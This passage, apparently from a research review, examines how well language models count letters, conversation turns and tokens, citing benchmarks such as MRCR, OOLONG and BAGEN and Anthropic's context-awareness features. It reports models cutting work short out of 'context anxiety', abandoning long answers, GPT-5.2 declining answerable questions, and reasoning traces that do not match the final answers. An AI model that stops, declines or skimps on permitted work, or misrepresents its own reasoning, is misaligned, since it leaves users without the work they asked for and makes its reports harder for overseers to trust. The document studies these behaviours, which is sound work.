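Some models ran out of tokens before they lost count, so the test gave only a lower limit on how far they could count. Dai and Fan repeated 16 such tests with four times the token limit, and the median change rose only from zero to one letter.

Their explanation is that identical letters don't show the model its place in the string. A model can write "42" after the 42nd letter, but it then has to find the 43rd, which looks the same as every other letter. To find it, the model would already need the count. Other long tasks don't have this problem. Claude Sonnet 5, with a counting capacity of 89, could follow a chain of about 300 links, because each link gives the next word to look for. It could also keep a running total through at least 320 written additions and subtractions.

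A comparison with another task supports this explanation. Dai and Fan gave models a written list of swaps between four objects and asked where one of the objects ended up. In 12 of 13 cases, reasoning increased the number of swaps the models could follow, by a median factor of 4.6. The models could reread the list and work through it again.

The researchers also examined 697 reasoning traces that led to wrong counts. In 434 of them, the final number didn't follow from the visible reasoning. The most common failure, found in 247 traces, was copying out or numbering the letters and then counting the copy. One model numbered its way to 1,000 before writing, "Okay, that was a simulation of counting to 1000." Others stopped at a round number, or rechecked the total until they ran out of tokens. Correct answers didn't always follow from the visible reasoning either. One model gave up its tally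 at 93 and then correctly answered 198. Visible reasoning may not reflect everything the network computes, and some companies show only a summary of the reasoning.

Models can copy text exactly only up to a certain length. Dai and Fan told two models to copy the letters exactly into a tool, without counting them. Gemini 3.7 Flash managed this up to 420 letters and Claude Sonnet 5 up to 448. Past those points, Gemini left out whole blocks and Claude added extra ones. A counting tool would therefore get the wrong text if the model had to copy a long string into it, but not if the tool could read the stored original.

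### The count inside the network

To find out where the count gets lost, Dai and Fan trained probes on six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. For strings within a model's capacity, the best probe, usually in an early layer, gave the exact count 69 to 96% of the time. Accuracy was 20 to 50 percentage points lower at the last layer.

Past the limit, no probe could read the exact count reliably. In five of the six models, the early-layer reading still rose by a third to a half of a letter for each letter added. In all six models, the last-layer reading fell as the string got longer. So the early layers keep a weakened signal of length that the later layers don't turn into a correct answer.

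The researchers then altered the networks to see which vectors the answer depends on. Changing the count that a probe reads at the final token had almost no effect, but changing it at every letter in the middle layers changed the answer in three of the six models. In another experiment, they replaced the vectors of the last eight to twelve letters with those from a different string and then added more letters. If those vectors carry the count, a model given vectors from a 30-letter string and then five more letters should answer 35, even though the visible text has a different length. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave exactly the predicted number in 10 of 13 tests, and two other models did so in fewer than half. These results suggest that the vectors of the last few letters carry the count forward, but not always reliably.

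Ait Hou and colleagues found something similar in lists of only 3 to 15 items, using open models from 2024 and 2025. When a model gave the wrong answer, a probe could still recover the true count 85 to 96% of the time. The models erred in different ways on identical prompts:

- Qwen 2.5 and the larger Gemma 2 model often replaced an odd number with a nearby even one. In one comparison, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was right on every ten-item list but on only 5% of eleven-item lists.
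- Llama 3.1 nearly always guessed too low when it was wrong.
- OLMo 2 returned to a few middling numbers, such as 8, 9 and 11.

Even the same mistake can have different causes. Ait Hou and colleagues reversed and halved the output of one late part of the network, which corrected 20 to 25% of the odd-number errors in two Qwen models but only about 5% in Gemma. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the change corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct answers wrong. Developers therefore can't assume that a correction developed for one model will suit another.

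### From identical letters to conversations

A model that can count only up to 50 identical letters may still be able to count more than 50 turns, because turns differ in content. In its reasoning, it can refer to "the message about the deposit", give it a number and look for the next one. This makes counting turns more like following a chain of links, and reasoning may help much more than it does with identical letters.

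Without reasoning, the differences between turns may not help a model count them. To count messages, it has to pick out the relevant ones from the surrounding text. Dai and Fan gave the six open models a similar task, counting a target letter scattered among other letters. The models answered correctly only 10 to 48% of the time, although the counts were well within the range they could handle when all the letters were identical.

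Tokens are closer to the letters in the test. They vary, but a long chat contains thousands of commas and common words, with little to distinguish one occurrence from another. A model could try to number every token in its reasoning, but the reasoning would be much longer than the chat. In six configurations that Dai and Fan examined, models used 9 to 230 reasoning tokens per letter counted. Even at the lowest rate, counting a 40,000-token chat would take 360,000 tokens of reasoning.

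## Finding and counting messages in a long conversation

In a long conversation, a user might ask for a total ("How many questions have I asked?"), for the message at a given position ("What was my seventh question?") or for the order of two messages ("Did I mention the deposit before the leak?"). A model may be good at one of these tasks and bad at another.

### Numbering the messages

Suppose a tenant and a model have exchanged 12 turns, six each, about a deposit. A model that reasons before it answers could write a short note on each of the tenant's messages:

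1. landlord kept the deposit
2. photos of the carpet
3. what the lease says about wear
4. asked for a letter
5. asked for a shorter letter
6. how long the landlord has to reply

With this list, all three questions are easy to answer. The tenant has sent six messages, the fourth asked for a letter, and the photos came before the lease. The list takes about 60 tokens, at about ten per note.

For a 300-turn chat, the model would need a list of 150 notes, or about 1,500 tokens. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, the chat would be 300,000 tokens long and the list would add only 0.5%. At Claude Fable 5's speed of about 65 tokens a second, writing the list would take about 23 seconds.

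Accuracy is a bigger problem than computation. If the model has a 1% chance of skipping or repeating each message, it will number six messages correctly 94% of the time, but 150 messages only 22% of the time. Even with a 0.1% chance, it would number all 150 correctly only 86% of the time. Slips are most likely where messages look alike. If a user has typed "continue" 40 times, those messages are identical, like Dai and Fan's letters, but the model could keep its place by using the replies in between, which still differ.

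A single counting error matters more for some questions than for others. If the model skips one early message in a 150-message conversation, it reports 149, which is close enough for judging whether the session has run long. But it also misnumbers every later message, though their order stays correct, so a user who asks for the 100th message gets the 101st.

### No direct test of turn counting

No published test appears to measure how accurately chat models count the turns in a conversation. One would be easy to build, because the software that stores a chat can count its messages exactly. The test would need to vary the number of messages separately from the amount of text, or a model could do well by guessing the number of messages from the amount of text. The existing evidence is indirect and comes from tests of finding messages, putting passages in order and counting other things.

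### Finding one message

In 2023, models often missed information in the middle of a long text. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied where that passage appeared. Accuracy was highest when the passage with the answer came first or last. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88% of the questions when it received only the right passage and 56% when it received no passages. With 20 or 30 passages and the right one in the middle, it could do worse than with none.

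Some models had the same trouble with plain lookup. Liu and colleagues gave them up to 300 pairs of random codes and asked for the code paired with a particular one. Claude 1.3 was nearly perfect at every length, but GPT-3.5-Turbo struggled with the longer lists, especially when the pair was in the middle. Putting the question both before and after the list made lookup nearly perfect but barely helped with the Wikipedia questions.

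Length seemed to matter more than position in *Context Rot* (2025), a report from Chroma, a company that builds search tools for AI applications. Chroma tested 18 models on finding one sentence in a long collection of essays or scientific papers. Moving the sentence among 11 positions made no notable difference. But accuracy fell as the collection grew, even though the question and the sentence stayed the same, and it fell faster when the two had less wording and meaning in common.

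Models also made more mistakes when the text contained sentences that resembled the answer. In one test, the question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, and the right answer was to write every week. Chroma added similar sentences, such as one saying that a college professor recommended writing every day. Adding one such sentence lowered accuracy, adding four lowered it further, and the effect grew as the text got longer. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 often replied that they could find no answer, while GPT models were more likely to give a confident wrong answer.

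This matters for long chats because they often stay on one subject. A tenant who has spent four hours discussing a deposit may have mentioned three sums of money and several deadlines, so a question about one of them has many near matches in the conversation.

The strongest models of 2026 rarely give a wrong answer to a direct question about something said earlier. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that these models answered about 98% of such questions correctly at lengths of up to 100,000 tokens, but were less reliable at bringing up the same facts when nobody asked.

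### Finding the sixth of eight identical requests

A benchmark called MRCR, short for multi-round co-reference resolution, is closer to asking for a user's seventh message. Google introduced it, and OpenAI later released an open version. Mai and Attia (2025), in *HELM Long Context*, a comparison of models from Stanford University, describe how that version works:

1. The test conversation is long and artificial. The user keeps asking for short pieces of writing, such as a formal letter about erasers or a riddle about cars, and a model has written a reply to each request.
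2. One request occurs two, four or eight times in identical words, each time with a different reply.
3. The last message asks for one of those replies, such as the sixth riddle about cars. The model must copy it out exactly, after a random string of ten characters.
4. If the string is missing, the answer scores zero. Otherwise, a program compares the answer with the correct reply.

The program measures how much of the two texts matches. If M is the number of characters in matching stretches and T is the total number of characters in both texts, the score is

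2M / T

Suppose the correct riddle and the model's answer each have 300 characters, and 270 of them match. The score is then 2 × 270 / 600 = 0.9. A model that copies the wrong riddle still gets some credit for stretches that happen to match, so an average score of 90% doesn't mean it found the right riddle nine times out of ten.

The best models of late 2026 have almost solved the hardest version, which has eight identical requests. The scores below come from the developers' own pages, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*.

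| Model | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 512,000 to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 66.3% | 55.5% |

Meta doesn't state how many identical requests its test used, but its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol match OpenAI's figures for eight requests. Neither company's page gives a score for any Claude model. Muse Spark improved by more than 30 percentage points from one version to the next, though Meta ran the newer version at a higher reasoning setting, which may explain part of the gain.

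Scores have risen quickly since 2025. The best score in Mai and Attia's comparison, published in September 2025, was 25.6%, and GPT-4.1 scored 21.4%. They used a different selection of conversations, so their figures aren't directly comparable with later ones. But their conversations were shorter, at no more than 128,000 words, which should have made the task easier.

Even a perfect MRCR score doesn't show that a model could find the 70th message in a chat. To answer "What was the sixth riddle about cars?", the model can look for requests for riddles about cars, ignore hundreds of other messages and count no further than eight, far below the median counting capacity of 50 letters. To find the user's 70th message, the model can only look for the marker that opens every user message, so it has to count 70 of them.

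MRCR also never requires a total. A model asked for the third riddle can stop counting when it reaches the third, without determining whether there are four or eight, or how many messages the whole conversation contains.

### Telling which message came first

A model can put two messages in order with only a rough idea of where each one was. Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, using Agatha Christie's novel *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, which is about 93,000 tokens long. They removed dates, chapter numbers and similar clues, then gave two Llama 3.1 models the whole text followed by two 50-word passages from it, and asked which passage came first.

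When the passages were far apart in the book, the models were right at least 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the passages were close together, accuracy was near 50%. The researchers gave a similar test to 97 people who had finished the novel within the past month, and their accuracy rose with distance in the same way. The smaller Llama model did about as well as these readers. The larger one did better than them at one range of distances, between 16,000 and 24,000 words.

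The models might have worked out the order from the plot, since a murder comes before its solution. To check, Pink and colleagues shuffled the novel in blocks of four sentences, which destroyed most of the plot but left the sentences readable. Accuracy barely changed, so the models must have relied mainly on where the passages stood in the text.

Pink and colleagues then looked for this position signal inside the networks and found that passages lay roughly in order along a single direction in the vectors of certain attention heads. When a passage appeared again in the question, one head retrieved the position signal from its first appearance. Interfering with this process affected the models' answers, so the models were using the signal. The signal didn't depend on RoPE.

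This is better evidence of a position signal in long texts than the earlier experiments, which covered at most 2,048 tokens. But the signal is too coarse for counting, because a model that can barely use it to order two nearby passages can't use it to distinguish the 70th message from the 71st.

*Assessing Episodic Memory in LLMs with Sequence Order Recall Tasks* (2024), which introduced this kind of test using nine books, found that models did well when the relevant text was in the context and poorly when they had seen the book only in training. Compaction may cause a similar problem, because a summary can keep two facts from a conversation without showing which came first.

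Both Llama models date from 2024. The researchers read each model's choice from the probabilities of the two possible answers, so the models could not reason before answering. A newer model that listed the messages first might do much better.

### Counting across the whole context

The best available evidence on counting in long texts comes from *OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that requires a model to use most or all of the context. The first half of the benchmark fills the context with items from collections of short texts, such as spam messages, news headlines and film reviews, and gives each item a date and a user number. The questions include how many items belong to a category, which category is most common for certain users, and whether a category became more common after a given date.

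The items don't show their categories, so the model has to classify each one and then count the results. Classifying a single item is easy by design. The researchers removed items that two weaker models both got wrong, at most 0.6% of any collection. The difficulty comes from the number of items. A context of 128,000 tokens holds about 1,300 news headlines.

Oolong gives partial credit for near misses when the answer is a number. If the true count is y and the model answers ŷ, the score is

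0.75^|y − ŷ|

An answer that is off by one scores 75%, one that is off by five scores 24%, and one that is off by ten scores 6%. This is strict for large counts. A model that counts 990 spam messages when there are 1,000 scores only 6%, though its answer would be good enough for most purposes.

The second half of Oolong uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which a group plays Dungeons & Dragons for four or five hours at a time. Fans have recorded every dice roll and spell, so there are reliable answers to questions such as how many rolls an episode contained. This half of the test is more like counting turns in a real chat, because the players wander off topic, return to earlier events and sometimes revise them. Inputs range from one episode (about 55,000 tokens) to 24 episodes (1.3 million tokens).

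The table gives scores out of 100, rounded to whole numbers.

| Model | Short texts, 8,000 tokens | Short texts, 128,000 tokens | One episode, 55,000 tokens | Three episodes, 175,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91 | 62 | 65 | 54 |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 46 | 59 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74 | 48 | 51 | 27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62 | 23 | 46 | 25 |

Every model in the table did worse on longer inputs. Google's downloadable Gemma 4 scored 79 on short texts at 8,000 tokens and 53 at 64,000. Bertsch and colleagues give no scores for GPT-6 Astra or Muse Spark 1.3. Both are much better than older models at MRCR, so they may also be better at this task.

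In one variation on the test, Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct category next to each short text, so the models only had to find the relevant items and add them up. The scores of the four models they tested rose by just 0.8 to 10.9 points. Role markers in a chat similarly label which messages came from the user. If adding up is the hard part, these markers won't make counting turns much easier.

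Oolong doesn't test whether models can count all the items in a context, because its instructions state the total. Counting every user message may be easier than counting the items in one category, because the model doesn't have to decide which ones qualify.

Oolong also shows how listing can fail when there are too many items. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, tended to label every item before deciding which ones mattered. In 2,400 sampled attempts, 56% ended without an answer, and 27% included debate over whether the task was possible. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro ran past its output limit on 45% of the questions about short texts. A 300-turn chat has far fewer items to list, so a model should be less likely to reach its output limit, but it could still lose its place.

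More reasoning did not reliably help either. With GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, the high reasoning setting improved scores only on texts of up to about 64,000 tokens. Bertsch and colleagues suspect that the model runs out of room to list every item in longer texts.

GPT-5.2 also scored badly, but this was because it often declined to answer. At 256,000 tokens it attempted only 32% of the questions about short texts, compared with 83% for GPT-5. It got 53% of its attempts right, compared with 45% for GPT-5, although it may have skipped the harder questions. Declining earns no credit on the benchmark, but a user may be better off being told that a model can't count the messages than getting a wrong number.

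### Why good recall doesn't provide a count

A question about an earlier message usually contains a clue to where the answer is. If a tenant asks what the landlord said about the carpet, the model can look for messages about the carpet and ignore the rest. The right answer is the same whether the chat contains 20 messages or 2,000. But if the question is how many messages there are, the model can't ignore any of them, because each one adds to the count, even if it says only "thanks".

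Attention is well suited to finding a message because it can put most of its weight on the few tokens that match the question. It is less suited to counting because a weighted average doesn't preserve the total, a weakness Yehudai and colleagues identified. A model can make up for this by numbering the messages in its reasoning, but it has to do that as a separate task because finding the carpet message doesn't produce a count.

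Search tools have a similar limitation. Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 a tool for searching the *Critical Role* transcripts and another for running code, and let it take up to five steps. GPT-5 scored 16 to 18 points lower than when it read the transcripts directly. A search returns the passages that best match a query, but counting requires every matching passage, and the results don't show how many the search missed.

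GPT-5.2 also did very well on MRCR but scored lower than GPT-5 on Oolong. Most of that gap came from GPT-5.2's refusals, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well it counts when it answers. It still shows that a developer can't use an MRCR score to predict whether a model will give a user a correct total.

After compaction, a model can recall details from messages it can no longer count. In the 60-exchange chat described earlier, suppose the user mentioned a £900 deposit in the third message and the summary included it. The model could recall the amount after four hours, but it would have only ten exchanges left to count.

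## Estimating tokens used, with and without a counter

An estimate within 10 or 20% of the true token count would usually be enough for a model to notice that a chat has grown long. The coarse position signal found inside networks suggests that such an estimate might be possible. The most direct test is in an appendix to *Context Language Models* (2026), a paper about software agents by Shao, Shen and colleagues. They gave three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the same 50 prompts of varying length, asked each model how many tokens its context held, and compared the answer with the count from the model's provider.

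GPT-5.4 gave the most accurate estimates, while Sonnet 4.6 tended to guess too low. On longer prompts, the models repeatedly guessed the same few figures, such as 6,200, 9,800 and 10,400 tokens. Shao and colleagues suspect that these figures came from token counts in the models' training data.

Estimates that recur across prompts of different lengths are harder to correct than ordinary inaccuracies. Suppose a model answers 9,800 for a prompt of 12,000 tokens and also for one of 20,000. The first answer is 18% too low and the second 51% too low, so no single correction fixes both, and a developer can't tell from the answers which prompt is longer.

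The test is small, and Anthropic has since released Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5. *TASE* (2025), a benchmark of how well models handle tokens in several languages, covers shorter texts. It found that most models' accuracy at counting words or tokens fell sharply as the text got longer, though OpenAI's o3 was an exception at lengths of up to 250. But the benchmark tests exact counts of short passages, which is closer to counting letters than to estimating the length of a long conversation.

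### Steady errors and random errors

How much a bad estimate matters depends on whether the errors all go the same way. Two measures capture the difference. If the true lengths are x₁ to xₙ and a model's estimates are x̂₁ to x̂ₙ, then

bias = (1/n) × Σ (x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)

mean absolute error = (1/n) × Σ |x̂ᵢ − xᵢ|

Bias is the average of the signed errors, so estimates that are too high offset estimates that are too low. Mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs. Suppose a context holds 40,000 tokens and a model estimates its length twice. If it answers 24,000 both times, the bias is −16,000 and the mean absolute error is 16,000. If it answers 24,000 and then 56,000, the mean absolute error is still 16,000 but the bias is zero.

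Suppose a developer instructs a model to suggest a break once the context passes 100,000 tokens. As in the 60-exchange chat, each exchange adds 2,000 tokens and takes four minutes, but this time the software never compacts the history. If we ignore the system prompt, the model should suggest the break after exchange 50.

A model that always guesses 40% too low will estimate 100,000 tokens only when the true figure is

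100,000 / 0.6 ≈ 167,000

The chat reaches that length at exchange 84, which is 34 exchanges, or more than two hours, too late. If the user stops at exchange 80, the alarm never goes off. It also never goes off if the software compacts the history at 100,000 tokens, because the model's estimate then never exceeds about 60,000.

Random error of the same size has the opposite effect. Suppose the model checks after every exchange, and each guess is equally likely to be 40% too high or 40% too low. At exchange 36 the context holds 72,000 tokens, so a high guess comes to 100,800 and sets off the alarm. Each check from then on has an even chance of setting it off. By exchange 39, after four of these checks, the chance that it has gone off is 15 in 16.

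| | Always 40% too low | 40% too high or too low at random |
|---|---|---|
| Bias at 100,000 tokens | −40,000 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error at 100,000 tokens | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| A single check at 100,000 tokens | No alarm | Alarm half the time |
| A check after every exchange | Alarm at exchange 84 | Alarm usually between exchanges 36 and 39 |
| Possible remedy | Set the threshold at 60,000 | Average many guesses |

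A developer can correct a consistent error after measuring it. Averaging reduces random errors, and the average of 16 independent guesses would usually be within about 10% of the truth. But a model that guesses twice about the same chat may well make the same mistake twice, which averaging doesn't fix. Neither remedy works if a model answers 10,400 for every long context, because its estimate never reaches 60,000 or 100,000.

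### A count partway through the text

Shao and colleagues also inserted a token count 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through each prompt and asked the models for the total again. The counts improved the estimates, and later counts helped more.

Simple arithmetic could explain this. A model that reads "75,000 tokens so far" has to estimate only the length of the text after that point. If the whole context holds 100,000 tokens and the model underestimates the last 25,000 by 40%, it will guess 75,000 + 15,000 = 90,000. Its error over the whole context falls from 40% to 10%. The error would be 20% if the count appeared halfway through the context and 30% if it appeared a quarter of the way through.

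### Context awareness in Claude models

A few of Anthropic's models have a feature called context awareness, which keeps a recent token count in the context without the developer having to switch it on. It adds the size of the context window, such as 200,000 tokens, to the system prompt of every request. After each tool call, it adds a line with the current figures, such as "Token usage: 35000/200000; 165000 remaining". The figures include images.

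The model gets a usage line only after a tool call. In a chat without tools, it can see how large its context window is but not how much of it is full. If the prompts in Shao and colleagues' test triggered no tools, this may be why Sonnet 4.6 could still guess too low, even though Anthropic listed it in June 2026 as a model with context awareness.

The figures also cover only the context window, not the whole session. After compaction, an alarm that relied on them would track the visible length perfectly but miss about four fifths of the tokens in the 60-exchange chat.

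Few models now have the feature. In June 2026, Anthropic listed it for Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and compared working without it to competing in a cooking show without a clock. Anthropic had added Sonnet 5 to the list by October, but by late November only Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, which is now deprecated, remained. Anthropic either withdrew the feature from Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 or corrected its documentation. Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and the other newer models receive no usage lines.

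Developers can give most of the newer models a countdown instead. Anthropic's *Task budgets* is a guide to this feature, which is still in beta. The developer sets the number of tokens Claude should spend on one task, and the system shows the model how many remain as it works. In the guide's example, a user asks Claude to check a program for security problems, with a budget of 100,000 tokens:

1. Claude spends 5,000 tokens on reasoning and a tool call, which leaves 95,000.
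2. The tool returns 2,800 tokens of results, and Claude spends another 4,000 on reasoning and a second tool call, which leaves 88,200.
3. The second tool returns 1,200 tokens, and Claude writes a 6,000-token report, which leaves 81,000.

The developer's program resends the whole history each time, but the countdown subtracts each piece of text only once. The budget is advisory, and Claude may overrun it if stopping would be more disruptive than finishing. A separate setting enforces a hard limit on each reply.

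A countdown for one task gets a fresh budget with each user message, so it isn't designed to measure a conversation. Currently, though, the system subtracts earlier messages that are still in the context from the new budget. If the user in the example asked a follow-up question, the countdown would start at about 81,000 instead of 100,000. A model that had both numbers could subtract one from the other to estimate how much of the conversation is still in its context. But Anthropic says only that the countdown works this way "today", so developers can't rely on it.

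Task budgets work with Claude Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, and Fable 5 and its successors. Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 get neither the countdown nor the usage lines. A developer can still write a count into the context of any of these models, and Anthropic offers a service that estimates a request's size before the developer sends it.

### Measuring the context with a tool

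A model could also look up the length of its context when it needs to. In Shao and colleagues' system, software keeps a copy of the context in a file and puts the file's location in the system prompt. The model can edit the file with ordinary command-line programs, and any edits change the context for the next turn. The system is meant to let models decide what to keep, but a model could also use a standard command to count the words in the file. In English, 30,000 words would be about 40,000 tokens. A program that splits text into tokens the way the model does would give a more exact figure.

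Because the tool reads the stored file directly, it avoids the copying errors that Dai and Fan found. Measuring on demand also keeps old figures from accumulating. Shao and colleagues warn that frequent messages from outside software can leave outdated information behind after a model edits its context. For example, if a model deletes half of a 30,000-token context, a line giving the length as 30,000 tokens may remain.

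A tool returns a figure only when the model calls it, and a model that has misjudged the length of a chat may not call it. The developer could require a call before every reply, but having the software add the count itself would be simpler. The file also leaves out any text the model has deleted.

Shao and colleagues suggest that future models could measure length on demand. In their own experiments, the software usually supplied the figures. In one, every tool result included the current size of the context, and they instructed Sonnet 4.6 to shorten the context once it passed 16,000, 24,000 or 32,000 tokens. They report that models can follow such instructions. Elsewhere, the software sent a reminder 2,048 tokens before the limit. They call such hints a temporary aid until models get better at judging length.

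### Context anxiety

Information about the remaining space in its context window can change how a model works. Cognition noticed this when it moved its coding agent, Devin, to Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (Cognition, 2025) reports that the model began to summarize its progress and hurry to finish as it approached the window's limit. It also took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it had plenty of room left. Cognition called this behavior "context anxiety", a term that applies whether or not the model feels anything.

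Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and it stated its wrong estimates very precisely. It therefore overestimated how many it had used, whereas Sonnet 4.6 underestimated this in Shao and colleagues' test. A session alarm based on Sonnet 4.5's estimates would go off too early, and applying the same correction to Sonnet 4.6 would make its late alarm even later. However, Cognition published no measurements of the errors, and the two situations differ because Devin was in the middle of long coding jobs.

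The errors are also surprising because Sonnet 4.5 has context awareness. If Devin received Anthropic's usage lines, the model had a correct figure in its context after every tool call and still acted on a wrong one. Anthropic said it built the feature so that models would persist with a task to the end.

Cognition first put a reminder at the start of the prompt. That wasn't enough, so it added another at the end. It then found that it worked well to switch on a version of the model with a million-token window but let Devin use only 200,000 tokens. A job that has used 150,000 tokens has filled 75% of a 200,000-token window but only 15% of a million-token one. With the larger window, the budget line in the system prompt would presumably state a million. The model then behaved normally, while Devin's own software enforced the 200,000-token limit.

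The problem occurs in more than one company's product. In October 2025, Anthropic warned developers that Claude might try to wrap up its work near the context limit. It advised those whose software compacts the context automatically to tell the model so and instruct it not to stop early. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* (2026), in very long sessions the model occasionally suggests a new session, offers to summarize and hand over the work, or does less of it. This happens most often when software shows the model a countdown of its remaining tokens, so Anthropic recommends hiding such counts where possible and otherwise reassuring the model that it has ample room.

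Task budgets deliberately use the same tendency to get Claude to finish as the countdown runs low. Whether the tendency is a fault or a benefit depends on whether the developer wants the model to respect the limit.

Here, a shortage of space triggers the suggestion to start a new session, so the suggestion depends on the size of the context window as well as the length of the chat. Without compaction, the 60-exchange chat would hold 121,000 tokens, including the system prompt. That fills 61% of a 200,000-token window but only 12% of a million-token one. With the larger window, there is little reason to suggest a new session, even though the user has spent the same four hours chatting. A count of tokens used would therefore suit a monitor for over-long chats better than a count of tokens left.

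### Estimating the length of an answer

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) tested whether context anxiety goes together with errors in estimating length. It used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 moves and 12 disks take 4,095. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, had to write out every move.

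A separate model then searched the reasoning for remarks that the answer would be too long to write out. This behavior differs somewhat from the one Cognition described, which concerned the space left after a long job rather than the length of one answer.

To test the estimates, the researchers gave each model its finished answer and asked how many tokens it contained, leaving out the reasoning. So the study measures how well models judge the length of their own output. It doesn't test whether they can judge the length of a conversation. The researchers calculated the ratio

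T = estimated tokens / actual tokens

On average, a model overestimated the answer's length by 24% when it had remarked that the answer would be too long, and underestimated the length by 19% otherwise. These figures are biases, so the typical error on a single answer could be larger.

The length of the Tower of Hanoi answers was also unusually easy to estimate, because every move has the same wording and takes about 13 tokens, or about 25 with Claude's tokenizer. A model could estimate a ten-disk answer by multiplying 1,023 moves by 13, which gives about 13,300 tokens. Chat messages vary too much for this shortcut, so average errors of about a fifth on these answers are not encouraging for estimating the length of a chat.

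After allowing for differences between models and puzzle sizes, Igbinedion and colleagues found that accuracy was 15 percentage points lower when the reasoning contained a remark about length. Correct answers with such a remark were 54% longer than those without. They argue that models give up because they overestimate how much they will have to write. But they asked for the estimates only after the models had answered, so the results don't show whether the models overestimated before or after giving up.

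Some of the remarks were probably justified. At 25 tokens a move, the 12-disk puzzle needs an answer of about 102,000 tokens, but the study allowed Claude models only 64,000. The panel of models that classified the reasoning also made errors. Measured against human judgments, it flagged 21% of the reasoning that contained no such remark and missed 20% of the reasoning that did.

The share of failures that the researchers attributed to context anxiety ranged from 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 73% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. It was only 11% for Sonnet 4.5, the model that prompted Cognition to coin the term.

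Training can reduce the behavior. Igbinedion and colleagues trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on correct solutions whose reasoning contained no remarks about length, using only puzzles with an even number of disks. On seven-disk puzzles, the rate of such remarks fell from 63% to 34%. Accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, so most of the failures must have had other causes. The training helped more with finding the shortest path through a small grid, where accuracy rose from 3.3% to 30%.

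### Forecasting the tokens still needed

A model with an accurate record of past usage may still be bad at predicting how much more it will use. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BAGEN* with five models on multi-turn tasks. They recorded each model working on a task without any limit. They then showed the model the recording up to each turn, along with the tokens used in every turn so far and a token limit for the whole task. The model had to give a range for the tokens it still needed, or answer that it could no longer finish within the limit.

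The researchers scored a range only for tasks that the model had in fact completed. A range that missed the true figure scored zero. If the true remaining amount was R and the range ran from L to H, a range that contained R scored

1 − (H − L) / R

For example, if a model still needed 1,000 tokens, a range of 800 to 1,200 would score 0.6. A range of 500 to 1,500 also contains the right answer but would score zero because it is too wide to be useful.

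Three of the tasks used token limits: Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets; Search-R1, which requires looking up facts to answer questions; and SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. The table shows how often the true figure fell within the model's range.

| Model | Sokoban | Search-R1 | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.4% | 23.1% | 30.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.1% | 36.5% | 22.3% |
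| GPT-5.2 Instant | 36.0% | 21.4% | 44.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.8% | 20.7% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 10.8% | 0.0% | 6.5% |

No model's range contained the correct number of tokens more than half the time on these tasks. All the models underestimated more often than they overestimated. Being good at a task didn't make a model good at estimating how many tokens it would use. Opus answered the most Search-R1 questions correctly, but Sonnet's ranges were right more often. The models had reasoning turned off or set low, so they might do better with more reasoning.

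Seeing more of a run didn't always improve the models' judgments. Gemini's judgments of whether it could finish a Sokoban puzzle were much better over the whole run than on the first turn, but Qwen's judgments on SWE-bench got worse. In failed runs, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of their budget. Their predictions changed sharply only in the last fifth.

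In a fourth task, managing a warehouse over 24 weeks, Lin and colleagues compared the forecasts with simple arithmetic. If an agent has spent C dollars in the first k of T turns, a straight-line forecast of its remaining spending is

(C / k) × T − C

At the same rate, an agent that has spent $40,000 in four of 12 turns would need another $80,000. The models usually beat this kind of forecast for warehouse space, but it often matched them for spending. It can't predict how long a user will continue a chat, because a chat doesn't have a fixed number of turns.

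A session monitor can avoid most of these difficulties because it only has to compare the tokens used so far with a threshold. The agents in this study had access to their past usage, and their errors came from predicting future usage. A monitor would need a forecast only if it had to decide, for example, whether a user was about to finish anyway.

Lin and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model to forecast better on Sokoban. Its accuracy at judging whether it could still finish rose from 25.5% to about 90%. After further training, its estimated token ranges contained the true figure only 47% of the time, up from 10.5%. Training on wider ranges, 1,000 tokens either side of the true figure, raised this to about 90% or more, but such ranges are almost useless in a task with a 2,500-token limit.

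Even poor forecasts were somewhat useful. Stopping a run as soon as the model predicted failure saved 28 to 64% of the tokens in runs that would have failed, depending on the model. It also lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the runs stopped early would have succeeded.

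## Turning conversation length into hours

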